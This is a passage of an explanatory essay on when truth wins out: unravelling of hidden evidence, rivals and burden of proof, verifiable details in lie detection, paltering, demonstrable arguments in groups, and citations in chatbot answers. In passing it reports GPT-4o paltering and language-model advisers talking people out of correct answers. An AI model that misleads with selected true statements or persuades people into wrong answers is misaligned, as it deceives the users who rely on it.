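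A small example shows how much difference this makes. Suppose quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and a random half of speakers have evidence of their quality. A speaker with evidence will show it if their quality is higher than listeners assume a silent speaker's to be, and will otherwise hide it. Call the dividing line *x*. Half of all speakers are silent because they have no evidence, and their average quality is 0.5. Another 0.5*x* of all speakers are silent because they are hiding evidence, and their average quality is *x*/2. The average quality of everyone who is silent is therefore

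(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5*x* × *x*/2) / (0.5 + 0.5*x*) = (1 + *x*²) / (2 + 2*x*)

A speaker on the line does equally well by showing or hiding, so this average must equal *x*. That gives 1 + *x*² = 2*x* + 2*x*², or *x*² + 2*x* − 1 = 0. The positive solution is √2 − 1, about 0.414.

So every speaker with evidence whose quality is below 0.414 hides it, and the unravelling stops there. About 71% of speakers say nothing, and 29% of those are hiding evidence. The hiders have an average quality of 0.21, but listeners rate them at 0.41. Honest speakers with no evidence lose out, because listeners rate them at 0.41 too, although their average quality is 0.5. Listeners estimate the silent group's average correctly, but they can't tell which of its members are hiding evidence.

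Hiding evidence keeps working until almost every speaker has some. If a share *p* of speakers have evidence, the same steps give *x* = √(1 − *p*) / (1 + √(1 − *p*)). When 90% of speakers have evidence, the bottom 24% of those still hide it, and when 99% have it, the bottom 9% still do.

To judge whether a speaker is withholding evidence, a listener needs to know what evidence should exist. Most sizeable companies keep accounts, so if one refuses to show them to a lender, the accounts would probably weaken its case for a loan.

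### How people read silence in an experiment

*Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) tested unravelling in the laboratory. A sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and could show it to a receiver or say nothing. The receiver then guessed the number. Receivers earned more for accurate guesses, and senders earned more when the guess was high. Every sender had the number, so receivers had no reason to think a silent sender might lack evidence. In theory, receivers should have guessed 1 whenever the sender said nothing.

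Senders showed favourable numbers and withheld unfavourable ones, so unravelling was only partial. This seems to be mostly because many receivers were not sceptical enough about what senders had withheld, which was evident in both their guesses and the beliefs they reported. On average, senders accurately predicted how receivers would behave, and how much they withheld depended strongly on whether they expected it to mislead receivers.

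Among the ten sellers in the table, the worst ones benefit from such trust. If buyers stop at the first row, they pay 5.5 for goods whose average quality is 3. If they go one row further and pay 3, only the bottom two or three sellers stay silent, and buyers still overpay by 1 to 1.5 on average. Good sellers lose nothing in either case, because they can prove their quality. Checkable evidence therefore still favours truth when listeners are this trusting.

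The receivers' excess trust appeared "in the absence of repeated feedback", so repeated feedback may reduce it. Jones and colleagues similarly found that people learned to resist bad advisers only when they saw the correct answers. A trader who deals with the same kind of seller every day might learn to interpret a seller's silence correctly, but someone who buys a house twice in their life or chooses a surgeon once probably won't.

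### A rival with the same evidence

Even a listener who doesn't question a speaker's silence can learn the truth if the speaker has an informed opponent. Milgrom and John Roberts made this argument in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (1986). Suppose a naive buyer assumes that any silent seller's goods are of average quality, 5.5. A seller whose goods have quality 4 would stay silent. But if a rival has the same inspection report and wants the buyer to pay less, the rival shows the report and the buyer pays 4. If the quality is 8, the rival stays silent and the seller shows the report. Whatever mistake the buyer makes, either the seller or the rival gains by correcting it and has the report to do so, so the buyer doesn't have to think about anyone's motives.

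A rival also repairs much of the damage in Dye's case. Suppose again that evidence exists for a random half of speakers, but that a rival now has it whenever the speaker does. A lone speaker reveals only good evidence, so listeners see evidence in 29% of cases. With the rival present, they see it in every case where it exists, which is 50%. Silence now means there is no evidence, so a naive listener is right to treat silent speakers as average. Honest speakers with nothing to show get their full 0.5 again, because speakers with bad evidence can no longer hide among them.

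All of this depends on the rival wanting the opposite outcome. Two tobacco companies may compete for customers, but neither gains by telling them about lung cancer. Economists have since built other models in which competition makes speakers reveal less. It also matters that neither side can fabricate evidence. If a false report is easy to produce, the buyer may get two conflicting reports and be no better off.

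### When one side knows more

In real disputes, the two sides rarely have the same evidence. A builder, for example, knows more than the client about what went into the walls. In *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (1998), Shin compared two ways of settling such disputes: an adversarial procedure, in which the arbitrator decides based on the cases both parties present, and an inquisitorial one, in which the arbitrator investigates alone. In Shin's model, the adversarial procedure is better even if the arbitrator would be, on average, as well informed as the parties.

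An arbitrator can make fewer mistakes by relying on evidence from two opposing parties than by investigating alone, even though the parties hide things. This is because the arbitrator can put the burden of proof on the party more likely to have evidence, and rule against that party if neither side produces any. Suppose, with invented figures, that builders do half of all disputed jobs properly. A builder who did the job properly can prove it 80% of the time, and a client whose builder botched the job can prove that 40% of the time. If neither produces evidence, the arbitrator rules against the builder. The arbitrator is then wrong only when the builder did good work but can't prove it, which happens in 20% of half the cases, or 10% of the total. An arbitrator who investigated alone and found the truth 60% of the time, the average of the two parties' chances, would have to guess in the other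 40% of cases and would get half of those wrong, for an error rate of 20%.

The advantage depends on placing the burden of proof on the right party. If the arbitrator ruled against the client whenever neither side had proof, the error rate would rise to 30%, which is worse than investigating alone. If both parties could prove their case 60% of the time, the two procedures would be equally accurate in this simple version.

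*Evidence Production in Adversarial vs. Inquisitorial Regimes* (Kobayashi and Froeb, 2000) is less favourable to relying on the parties' evidence, and finds that neither system is always better. In its model, evidence is costly to produce and each party presents its most favourable piece. An adversarial court judges from those two extremes, while an inquisitorial court averages its evidence. Elementary statistics suggests why the better system varies. The midpoint between the highest and lowest measurements is a very good estimate when measurements spread evenly between fixed limits, but a very poor one when they occasionally include a freak result, because one of the parties will choose to present it.

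*An Experimental Comparison of Adversarial versus Inquisitorial Procedural Regimes* (2000), by Michael Block, Jeffrey Parker and colleagues, tested how well the two procedures uncover hidden facts. Participants acted out a simple civil dispute in which one party knew the decisive facts and the other either knew nothing or had at least a hint. The inquisitorial procedure, which relies on a neutral judge, uncovered more when the less informed party knew nothing, and the adversarial procedure uncovered more when that party had a hint. This makes sense if an opponent contributes mainly by knowing where to look, because an opponent without a hint has a strong motive to search but nothing to pursue.

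*Some Experimental Evidence on Decision Making* (Block and Parker, 2000) uses data from disputes in which the decisive facts never came out. It tests Shin's prediction that adversarial and inquisitorial decision-makers would react to this failure in systematically different ways. The burden of proof matters most in these disputes, because the decision-maker still has to rule for one side.

An opponent is most useful when they have the same evidence as the speaker, or at least know roughly what it is. An opponent who knows nothing can still point out that the speaker has produced no proof, but this counts against the speaker only if they would be expected to have some.

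### Checkable details as a sign of honesty

Psychologists who study lie detection have applied a similar idea, the *verifiability approach*, to ordinary statements. *Digging Further Into the Speech of Liars* describes the dilemma behind it. Liars want to include plenty of detail because they believe a detailed account sounds honest, but they also want to avoid false details that an investigator might check. They can do both by giving details that nobody can check. *The Science of Lie Detection by Verbal Cues* contrasts a suspect who says she was alone in her kitchen at the time of a burglary with one who says she was on the number 25 bus.

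An investigator who uses this approach counts the details that someone could check. *Verbal Lie Detection*, a review of the field, lists what qualifies: activities that the speaker carried out with a named person, that a named person witnessed, that a camera recorded, or that left a trace such as a phone call or a receipt. The investigator doesn't have to check any of them, because the possibility of a check is supposed to be enough to keep liars from offering them.

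Most lie-detection methods work less well once suspects know about them. In a 2014 experiment, Galit Nahari, Aldert Vrij and Ronald Fisher tested whether this is also true of checking how verifiable a statement is. They collected written statements from 44 liars, who had committed a mock crime, and 43 innocent truth-tellers. They told half of the participants beforehand that someone would check how verifiable their statements were. The warning led truth-tellers, but not liars, to add checkable details, which made the lies easier to detect. An honest person can respond to such a warning by finding evidence, such as a receipt, that a liar doesn't have.

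Later studies mostly support this difference, though it is modest. *The Verifiability Approach* (2021), a meta-analysis, pooled 20 comparisons with 1,532 participants and found that truth-tellers gave more checkable details than liars, by 0.42 standard deviations. The difference depended on whether researchers had told people to include details an investigator could check, and *Verbal Lie Detection* reports that this instruction makes it larger. The proportion of details that were checkable differed slightly more, by 0.49 standard deviations. Uncheckable details did not distinguish the two groups, so liars seem to leave out checkable details without replacing them with uncheckable ones, which counts against part of the theory.

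A difference of 0.42 separates truth-tellers from liars only weakly. If both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, a randomly chosen truth-teller will give more checkable details than a randomly chosen liar about 62% of the time. An investigator who drew the line midway between the two averages would classify 58% of people correctly, compared with 50% by guessing. A statement above that line has a likelihood ratio of about 1.4, which would raise belief in it only from 50% to 58%, too weak to justify a conviction. Checking the details, by phoning the named witness or asking for the receipt, could give far stronger evidence than counting them.

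These experiments may also overstate how well the method works on real suspects, who have a very strong incentive to appear credible. In another meta-analysis, of 28 comparisons, the average difference was 0.49 standard deviations, but it was smaller when participants had an incentive to appear credible. However, the difference was considerably larger when the statement was the suspect's alibi, the kind of statement police would most want to use the method on.

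Like Dye's honest managers, the suspect in the kitchen may be telling the truth but have little way to show it, since an evening alone at home leaves no witnesses and few receipts. A method that rewards checkable details will count against her anyway, and a guilty suspect can pass for someone like her by claiming to have stayed at home.

### Misleading people with true statements

A more careful liar could give many checkable details, all of them true. A suspect might describe the bus, the restaurant and the friend who paid, and be vague only about the ten minutes that matter. An investigator could check every detail and find nothing wrong. Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering, and GPT-4o seems to have turned to it once researchers told it to be accurate.

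*Artful Paltering* (Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes paltering from two more familiar kinds of deception. A seller whose car has failed to start twice this month could lie outright by saying it has never failed, or lie by omission by not mentioning the problem. A palterer says truthfully that the car started first time this morning and lets the buyer draw the wrong conclusion. Learning to distrust silence doesn't protect the buyer from paltering, because the seller has given a relevant, specific and accurate answer.

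Rogers and colleagues studied paltering, which is misleading people with true statements, in two pilot studies and six experiments, mainly about negotiation. They found that paltering is common and that many negotiators prefer it to lying outright. Palterers were likely to get a better deal than people who told the truth, but they also ran a greater risk of reaching no deal and of damaging their reputations. Palterers pointed out that what they had said was true, but the people they had misled cared about the false impression and judged paltering especially harshly when it came in reply to a direct question. The studies involved more than 1,750 participants, as Time reported, and in one of them more than half of the business executives surveyed admitted to paltering.

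In the Harvard Gazette's *Deceiving with the truth* (2014), Todd Rogers said that paltering (misleading people with true statements) "has the same effect as lying" but that people who do it may feel less deceptive than liars. If so, a rule against false statements may lead some people to palter instead of lie, without feeling they have done much wrong.

One of the co-authors, Francesca Gino, later faced allegations of fabricating data in other papers, which she denies. According to Many Co-Authors' *Living #49*, three of the four other authors state that Gino was not involved in collecting the data for any of this paper's six main experiments, and the fourth doesn't know. The same three say that she was involved in the second pilot study, whose data Rogers has posted online. The main results therefore don't seem to depend on data that Gino collected.

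These experiments show that paltering can work, but they don't measure how much less a listener should believe a well-chosen set of facts. That depends on how many facts the speaker had to choose from. Suppose a product has undergone ten independent tests. A good product has a 70% chance of passing each test, and a bad one has a 40% chance. The seller shows the buyer genuine certificates for three tests the product passed. A buyer who starts out 50% confident that the product is good, and thinks these were the only three tests, will calculate a likelihood ratio of (0.7/0.4)³, or about 5.4, and become 84% confident.

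But the seller chose which certificates to show. A good product passes at least three tests out of ten almost every time, and a bad one does so 83% of the time. The correct likelihood ratio is therefore about 1.2, which justifies only 55% confidence that the product is good. With twenty tests to choose from, the ratio would be 1.004, and the certificates would be almost useless as evidence. The certificates themselves are the same in all of these cases, so a fact-checker who examined them one by one would mark all three as genuine, and the buyer might come away even more confident.

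In Milgrom's version of this problem, the buyer can take in only a few of the seller's many pieces of data, so the seller can do no better than to report the most favourable ones. The buyer is not fooled, because they know how many pieces there were and assume that the rest are no better than the worst one shown. A real buyer may not know whether the seller ran three tests or three hundred, and asking for that number would often be more useful than checking another certificate.

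A rival who has the full results could solve the problem by showing the failures. A typical bad product passes four of the ten tests and fails six. A buyer who saw all ten results would be only 13% confident that the product was good, instead of 84%.

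## Reasoning the listener can follow

A buyer who sees three genuine certificates still has to wonder what the seller left out, but with some arguments the listener can see everything that matters. One example is a puzzle by the computer scientist Hector Levesque. Paul is looking at Linda, and Linda is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. Is a married person looking at an unmarried one? The answer is yes. If Linda is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she isn't, Paul is looking at her, and he is married. Most people answer that it can't be determined, because they don't know whether Linda is married. But the puzzle supplies its premises, so they can check the logic without trusting the speaker.

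Valid steps from true premises never lead to a false conclusion, so every argument for a false conclusion contains a mistake. How much this favors truth depends on how well listeners spot the mistake. Suppose a listener judges each step of a three-step argument correctly 95% of the time, and accepts the conclusion only if all three steps look right. They accept a sound argument 86% of the time and an argument with one bad step 4.5% of the time. The likelihood ratio is 19, which is enough to raise belief from 50% to 95%. A listener who can only guess at each step accepts both arguments equally often and learns nothing.

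### When an answer can be demonstrated

The psychologists Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis (1986) called an answer *demonstrable* if it meets four conditions:

1. The group agrees on a system of ideas for solving the problem, such as algebra.
2. The group has enough information to solve the problem within that system.
3. Members who can't solve it know enough to recognise a correct solution when someone proposes one.
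4. The member with the solution has the ability, motivation and time to demonstrate it.

Finding the area of a circle of radius 5 meets all four conditions if the group remembers some algebra. Choosing the best painting in an art show fails the first, because the jury may not agree on whether originality matters more than technique.

If an answer is fully demonstrable, one member who has it should be able to convince the rest of the group. Psychologists call this "truth wins". Under "truth-supported wins", the correct member needs an ally who also has the right answer. The difference is large when few people can solve the problem. If 20% of individuals are right, the chance that nobody in a random group of five is right is 0.8⁵, or 33%, so 67% of groups should succeed under truth wins. The chance that exactly one member is right is 5 × 0.2 × 0.8⁴, or 41%. Those groups would fail under truth-supported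 wins, so only 26% would succeed. With a majority vote, only 6% would.

The same group can reach its answers in different ways on different problems. In *Social decision schemes of the same four-person groups*, Laughlin, Kerr and colleagues (1976) gave 501 high-school students two tests, first individually and then either in groups of four or alone again. The "truth wins" pattern best described the groups on the Remote Associates Test, which asks for a word that connects three others. If the words are "cottage", "Swiss" and "cake", anyone can see that "cheese" fits once somebody suggests it. On a general test of mental ability, the correct answer prevailed when three or four members knew it, but a lone correct member faced strong pressure to conform.

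Groups can also be better at rejecting errors than at recognising the truth. In *Collective Versus Individual Induction* (Laughlin, VanderStoep and Hollingshead, 1991), people had to work out a hidden rule from examples. Groups of four recognised correct rules only about as well as the second-best of four people working separately, but they matched the best of the four at rejecting rules that didn't fit the evidence. A group member can refute a rule with one counterexample, but a member who has the right rule can't prove it while other rules also fit all the examples so far.

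### The selection task, alone and in groups

Much of the evidence on group reasoning comes from a puzzle that Peter Wason introduced in 1966. In a typical version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. Which cards must you turn over to test the rule that a card with a vowel on one side has an even number on the other? Many people choose A and 4. The right answer is A and 7, because a vowel behind the 7 would break the rule and nothing behind the 4 could.

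According to *Reasoning as a social competence*, only about 10% of people solve the standard Wason selection task alone. When Moshman and Geil (1998) had people discuss it in small groups, 70% to 80% got it right. "Truth wins", the idea that a group succeeds whenever one member has the right answer, can't fully explain this improvement. It predicts that only 47% of groups would succeed, even if every group had six members. Some groups probably pieced together an answer that no member had at the start. Something similar must have happened in *Groups perform better than the best individuals on letters-to-numbers problems* (2006), where groups of three to five cracked a code in fewer attempts than the best of the same number of people working alone.

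Later studies of the selection task found smaller but still large improvements. Mercier and colleagues (2016) reported that success rates rose from 20% alone to 63% in groups, and *Collective Induction Without Cooperation?* (Maciejovsky and Budescu, 2007) reported a rise from 9% to 50%. Maciejovsky and Budescu also found that participants learned just as much when competitive auctions replaced discussion, and attributed this to pooled information and feedback from the payoffs. People can therefore learn the right answer from each other without cooperating or discussing it, so a group's success doesn't prove that good arguments caused it.

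### Separating arguments from confidence

The member with the right answer might also win just by sounding sure. When Zarnoth and Sniezek (1997) had pairs solve easy mathematical problems, all 24 pairs in which the more confident partner was right adopted that partner's answer, but so did 7 of the 12 in which the more confident partner was wrong.

Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014), in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*, tested arguments without any signs of confidence. They gave 42 students in Paris three short problems. In one, the student has to find the price of a ball that is $1 cheaper than a bat, given that buying both costs $1.10. (It is 5 cents, though most people say 10.) Each student then read a printed argument that another participant had given. Students switched answers in 18 of 40 cases when they had the wrong answer and read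 an argument for the right one, but in none of 35 cases when they had the right answer and read an argument for the wrong one.

Levesque's puzzle produced the same pattern online. Of 166 people who gave the usual wrong answer, 65 changed their minds after reading one good argument, and 62 of them could then explain the right answer themselves. None of the 19 people who understood the puzzle from the start changed their answer. People who were very sure of their wrong answer changed their minds about as often as those who were less sure.

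One weakness of this comparison is that people who solve a puzzle alone may be better reasoners, and may already have considered and rejected the argument for the wrong answer. One of the control experiments avoided this problem by changing the question to whether a married person was looking at another married person, which makes "cannot be determined" correct, and reusing the old argument for "yes". Only 1 of 26 people who had answered correctly switched, whereas 21 of 50 had switched when the argument was valid. Participants were clearly responding to the logic and not just the wording. But the fallacy was easy to spot, because the reused argument plainly answered a different question.

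Trouche's team then let 98 Swiss students discuss Levesque's puzzle in groups of three to five. The share with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. All 11 groups where someone had understood the puzzle beforehand adopted that person's answer, including five where a single member faced unanimous opposition. The researchers excluded one group that knew the argument but rejected it because its members thought a widow might count as neither married nor unmarried. In Laughlin and Ellis's terms, this group didn't accept the system of ideas that the puzzle assumes.

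Aramovich and Larson (2013), in *Strategic demonstration of problem solutions by groups*, found that confidence mattered more than correctness, partly because a person who was the only one in the group with the right answer often kept quiet if unsure of it. Trouche and colleagues point out that some people get a multiple-choice question right by luck and have no good argument for their answer, so in their own experiments they counted only people who could justify theirs. The two results are compatible because a good argument can defeat a confident opponent, but only if somebody understands it and says it aloud.

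### How an unpopular answer spreads

A false rumour can spread without anybody checking it. *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs* (Claidière, Trouche and Mercier, 2017) examines whether a correct but counter-intuitive answer can spread too. The researchers gave the bat-and-ball problem and Levesque's puzzle to 226 students in 12 groups. In six groups, students could discuss the problems with their neighbours, and in the other six they could only show each other their answers. Where students could talk, those who had been convinced went on to convince others, and the right answer spread even when only 2 of 14 members had it at first. Seeing other people's answers without discussion did not speed up learning. In one discussion group, nobody had the right answer at the start, and the group never found it.

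In a second experiment, people passed written arguments along chains of eight generations. The researchers started the chains with four correct arguments from people who had seen only the puzzle. After that, they passed on an argument only if its writer had started with the wrong answer and changed their mind after reading the previous argument. The last arguments were about as convincing as the first. Participants seem to have rebuilt the arguments instead of memorising them. When the researchers supplied deliberately incomplete arguments, 18 of the 26 people who were convinced wrote out a complete one. This gives true claims an unusual advantage, because anyone who understands a sound argument can repair a garbled copy of it.

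Majority opinion and authority persuaded fewer people than arguments did. When Claidière's team told people that 45 of 50 earlier participants had chosen the correct answer, nobody switched. When the experimenters themselves announced the right answer, 39% of those who had been wrong accepted it, compared with 78% when the experimenters also gave the argument. Only 7 of the 22 people who accepted the answer without the argument could justify it, so most had nothing convincing to pass on.

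Majorities matter more when people can't work out the answer for themselves. In *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, participants judged 60 realistic claims in a mock social-media feed, and nearly everyone moved towards the consensus.

Even a sound argument may not convince most people if they hear it only once. Claidière and colleagues modelled a population in which 10% of each generation finds the answer alone and the rest hear arguments from the generation before. If a correct argument has a 50% chance of convincing a listener well enough to pass it on, and everyone hears one argument, the share *p* who are right settles where *p* = 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5*p*, or about 18%. If everyone hears three arguments, it settles at about half. In one of their experiments, written arguments did worse than the model assumes. Only a third of the people who had been wrong both changed their minds and gave a complete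 argument afterwards.

### Are people better judges than advocates?

In *The Enigma of Reason* (2017), Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber argue that discussion helps because human reasoning evolved for exchanging arguments with other people, not mainly for solitary thought. On this view, people are lazy and biased when arguing for their own side but more demanding when evaluating someone else's arguments. In an interview with Boyd (2018), they note that psychologists love problems with a compelling but wrong intuitive answer. A lone reasoner tends to find excuses for that answer, while in a group someone else has a reason to challenge it.

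The results on Levesque's puzzle fit this theory but don't show that it's right. Only 19 of 215 people both answered correctly and gave a correct justification unaided, but 62 of the 166 who gave the usual wrong answer could do both after reading an argument. That would happen with any problem whose answer is hard to find and easy to check, whatever reasoning evolved for. A better test has people judge the same argument as their own and as somebody else's. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* (2016), Trouche, Mercier and two colleagues showed participants one of their own earlier arguments as if another person had written it. Among those who didn't notice, more than half rejected it, and they were more likely to reject it if it supported a wrong answer. People were therefore both harsher on arguments they thought were someone else's and better at telling good ones from bad ones.

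Moshman, whose experiment with Geil is among the best evidence for group reasoning, accepts that groups can also be less rational than their members. The sociologist Noah Friedkin told UC Santa Barbara that groups run a "substantial" risk of adopting false positions even when a method for finding the truth exists and people can explain it to each other. In his mathematical model, the outcome depends on who influences whom within the group.

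In earlier experiments, Stanovich and West found that on some problems, such as those about base rates, arguments for the accepted answer were no more convincing than arguments against it. Trouche and colleagues reply that experts have long disputed the right answers to these problems, so untrained participants could hardly be expected to settle them. This reply is reasonable, but it could make the theory impossible to refute if every failure is taken as proof that the answer wasn't demonstrable. To avoid that, researchers would have to check beforehand whether participants know the relevant concepts and agree on what would count as a solution.

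### Where sound arguments lose

One arithmetic problem seemed to meet the conditions, but groups still had trouble with it. A collector buys a stamp for €60, sells it for €70, buys it back for €80 and sells it for €90. The profit is €20, because the collector paid €140 and received €160. Many people say €10, reasoning that the collector lost €10 by buying the stamp back for more than the earlier selling price. When Trouche's team gave ten-year-olds two other arithmetic problems, the right answer prevailed in 14 of the 15 groups where at least one child had it. With the stamp problem, it prevailed in only 8 of 13, and confident children often won with the wrong answer. The children who were right could do the sum but perhaps couldn't explain what was wrong with the other argument. Convincing someone may require finding their mistake as well as giving a proof.

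On questions of judgement, nobody can offer a proof, and people may learn little from each other beyond how many hold each view. *Voting, deliberation and truth* models this with equally reliable people, each right more than half the time, who vote repeatedly and update on the results. It proves that if the first majority is wrong, everyone eventually becomes certain of the wrong answer. The same could happen to a panel of judges who only compare verdicts. At work, people may not even be trying to find the truth. Nate Meikle, who studies organisational teams, told Niccum (2022) that someone might care more about pleasing the boss than about getting the right answer.

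Bad arguments can also look like proofs. Let *a* = *b*. Then *a*² = *ab*, and subtracting *b*² from both sides gives *a*² − *b*² = *ab* − *b*². This factorises to (*a* + *b*)(*a* − *b*) = *b*(*a* − *b*). Dividing both sides by *a* − *b* gives *a* + *b* = *b*. Since *a* = *b*, this means 2*b* = *b*, so 2 = 1. The mistake is dividing by *a* − *b*, which is zero, but someone who has forgotten the rule against dividing by zero could check every line and find nothing wrong.

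A dishonest speaker can choose where to put the mistake. Suppose the listener from the earlier example, who judges most steps correctly 95% of the time, misses one particular kind of error half the time. The listener will accept a three-step argument with that error 45% of the time instead of 4.5%. The likelihood ratio falls from 19 to 1.9, so accepting the argument should raise belief only from 50% to 66%.

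The wrong arguments in Trouche's experiments came from ordinary people explaining honest mistakes. Skilled persuaders defend false answers much more successfully. The advisers in Jones and colleagues' experiments, usually language models, often talked even confident people out of correct answers, although the AI advisers used mathematics more when defending the truth. Some of those people may have been right without knowing why, which would have made them easier to mislead than the participants who had understood Levesque's puzzle.

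Listeners who lack the necessary concepts can't follow even an honest proof. Levin and Druyan (1993) gave schoolchildren a physics problem that depends on the difference between ordinary speed and speed of rotation, and the children did worse after discussing it. Trouche and colleagues suggest that, given what the children knew, the arguments for the wrong answer may have been better.

People can defer to someone who knows more, but the reasons for deferring don't spread as easily as a proof. In *Obstacles to the spread of unintuitive beliefs* (2019), participants in the United States and Japan saw first-hand evidence that an expert was good at a perceptual task, and most adopted the expert's answer. When they tried to pass the answer on, only a minority mentioned the expertise. Other participants, who read about the expert's competence instead of seeing it, deferred significantly less.

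## Named sources, track records and penalties for error

A listener who can't follow an argument can still judge the person making it. This is why people often ask speakers to be more transparent, which can mean saying where a claim comes from, disclosing their own interests and doubts, or showing how often they have been right before.

Naming sources, disclosing interests and doubts, and keeping track records could each be harder for someone making false claims than for an honest speaker. Someone with a false claim has to find a source that seems to support it, and a reader might open that source. Someone who is paid to mislead, or who knows their evidence is weak, would have to reveal the best reason not to believe them. Someone who is often wrong will build up a bad record, if somebody compares their claims with what happened.

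### Citations that nobody opens

Chatbots now often attach citations to their answers, so researchers can measure how much a citation adds to trust in an otherwise similar answer. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (Ding, Facciani and colleagues, 2025), 303 participants asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own choosing and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some participants got citations to web pages that a search engine had found for the answer, while others got random pages from earlier participants' questions. Each citation appeared as a number, and participants had to hover over it to see the page's address.

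Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, so the first citation accounted for nearly all of the increase. After adjustment for participants' backgrounds, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points and random ones by 0.13. Ding and his co-authors conclude that citations raise trust even when they are random, but these figures only weakly support that. Given the size of the groups and the spread of the ratings, a rise of 0.13 could easily be due to chance. The analysis also treats the ten ratings from each person as independent, which makes every result look more certain than it is.

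*Human Trust in AI Search* (Li and Aral, 2025) provides stronger evidence. In its preregistered experiment, 4,927 American adults saw AI-generated search results on topics such as gun control and vaccine schedules. Adding reference links increased participants' trust in the results and their willingness to share them. It made no difference whether the links were valid or included broken and invented ones.

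*Search Arena* (2025) found something similar when people chose between answers from two AI search systems. Irrelevant citations made people favour an answer almost as much as citations that supported its claims (coefficients of 0.27 and 0.29). Citations that contradicted the claims had no significant effect.

Some audiences are more careful about citations. On questions about scientific literature, *SciArena* (2025) found a clear preference for citations that were relevant and correctly attributed. In *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026), human judges marked down answers whose citations didn't match their own reference lists, but readers can spot this mismatch without opening any sources. With most readers, someone arguing for a false claim seems to risk little by citing a real but unrelated page.

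### When people do check

People rarely check citations. In the experiment with random citations, participants looked at an address for only about 10% of the answers that had any (193 of 1,976). Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems. ChatGPT's references attracted the most clicks, at a rate of only about 12%. The students were still mostly very satisfied with the answers.

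Participants who checked citations trusted the answers less, but checking didn't necessarily lower their trust, because Ding and colleagues didn't randomly assign who would check. They suggest that people check because they are already suspicious. Checking seemed to remove any benefit from a random citation, since answers whose random citations were checked scored 7.55 for trust, no better than answers with no citation. However, people who had checked a random citation didn't become detectably less trusting of the chatbot's later answers.

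*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) is the most direct test of whether sources favour truth. Its 308 participants answered hard two-option questions, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, after seeing an AI's answer. When the AI gave only its answer, they agreed with it 67.2% of the time when it was right and 78.2% of the time when it was wrong. Adding three clickable sources raised agreement with right answers to 73.4% and lowered agreement with wrong ones to 68.2%. This was a combined shift of about 16 points in favour of right answers, even though participants opened a source for only 28% of the answers that had them. Adding a paragraph of explanation instead of sources raised agreement with right answers by 11 points and with wrong answers by 5.

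Forty-five participants wrote that they had gone against the AI when its sources contradicted it. They could do so because the researchers had attached real, mostly accurate pages to both right and wrong answers. A system that makes an unintentional mistake might well cite a page that reveals the mistake. A speaker who wants to mislead would pick pages that seem to agree, so citing sources would probably give truth a smaller advantage in that case.

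Checking helps people more when it takes less effort. In one experiment in *Linking Event-sequence Data Claims to Analytic Provenance in Chatbots* (2026), 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis rated ten chatbot statements about an online shop's visitors, on a scale from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). Four of the statements were wrong.

| What participants saw | Average rating of correct statements | Average rating of wrong statements |
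|---|---|---|
| The statement alone | 1.11 | 1.63 |
| The statement with program code and its output | 2.40 | 0.03 |
| The statement with each step of the analysis, and errors marked in red | 2.79 | −2.17 |

The red marks showed participants which statements were wrong, so the last row mostly shows that people believe a fact-checker. The code had no such marks but still made people more confident in correct statements and less confident in wrong ones.

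Checking an AI's false answer can lower people's trust in it when a warning alone does not. Liao and Sundar, in *Chat but Verify*, had 477 people try an AI health assistant that gave them false information, such as the claim that ginger can treat cancer more effectively than chemotherapy. People trusted the assistant more when it was more conversational. Some participants saw a small warning icon, some had to click a button to verify the answer, some could choose to click, and the rest had no such option. According to McVerry (2026), in *Chatty chatbots can mislead users, but verification tools help, researchers find*, trust fell only among those who clicked, and nearly half of the people who had the choice did so. Because every answer was false, the experiment can't show whether verification helped people tell true answers from false ones or just made them more suspicious.

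Knowing which answers need checking also helps, but people seem to be bad at it. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), in *The Decision to Verify*, tracked the browsing of 199 people who answered six difficult questions with help from a chatbot that was wrong half the time. Of these, 82 consulted ordinary websites for all six questions and 63 for none. Those who trusted chatbots less checked more, but people were no more likely to check when the chatbot was wrong. Consulting another AI system was associated with higher accuracy, but visiting ordinary websites wasn't, perhaps because the researchers had chosen the chatbot's wrong answers from the most common misleading answers in search results.

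Aslett, Guess and colleagues (2022), in *News credibility labels have limited average effects on news diet quality*, added credibility ratings for news sources to people's social media feeds and search results. Their randomised experiment combined surveys of 3,337 people with browsing data from 968 of them. After three weeks, the researchers detected no average change in how much people read from low-quality sources. The labels also didn't reduce belief in popular falsehoods about COVID-19 and the Black Lives Matter movement. The heaviest consumers of misinformation did show signs of improvement.

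Checking a claim helps only if it leads readers to information more reliable than the claim itself. Yazan and colleagues cite five experiments by Aslett and others in which searching online made people 18–22% more likely to rate false or misleading articles as true.

How much citing a source favors truth depends heavily on how many readers check it. Suppose, using invented figures, that the cited source supports 90% of true claims and 30% of false ones. A reader who starts at 50% and opens the source should move to 75% if it supports the claim and to 12.5% if it doesn't. On average, such readers end at 69% for true claims and 31% for false ones, a gap of about 38 points. If only one reader in ten opens the source, and the rest react only to seeing a citation, the gap across all readers is less than 4 points. Even one reader who checks can widen it by telling the others what the source says.

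### Admitting drawbacks and doubts

Speakers who admit a weakness may lose some support immediately. Michael Bang Petersen and colleagues studied this during the pandemic in preregistered experiments with more than 13,000 people, half Danes and half Americans. They found that openness about the negative features of COVID-19 vaccines made people less willing to accept them but raised trust. Aarhus University's *Why we need to talk openly about vaccine side effects* argues that the gain in trust is worth the lower acceptance, because health authorities will need that trust for revaccination or in the next crisis.

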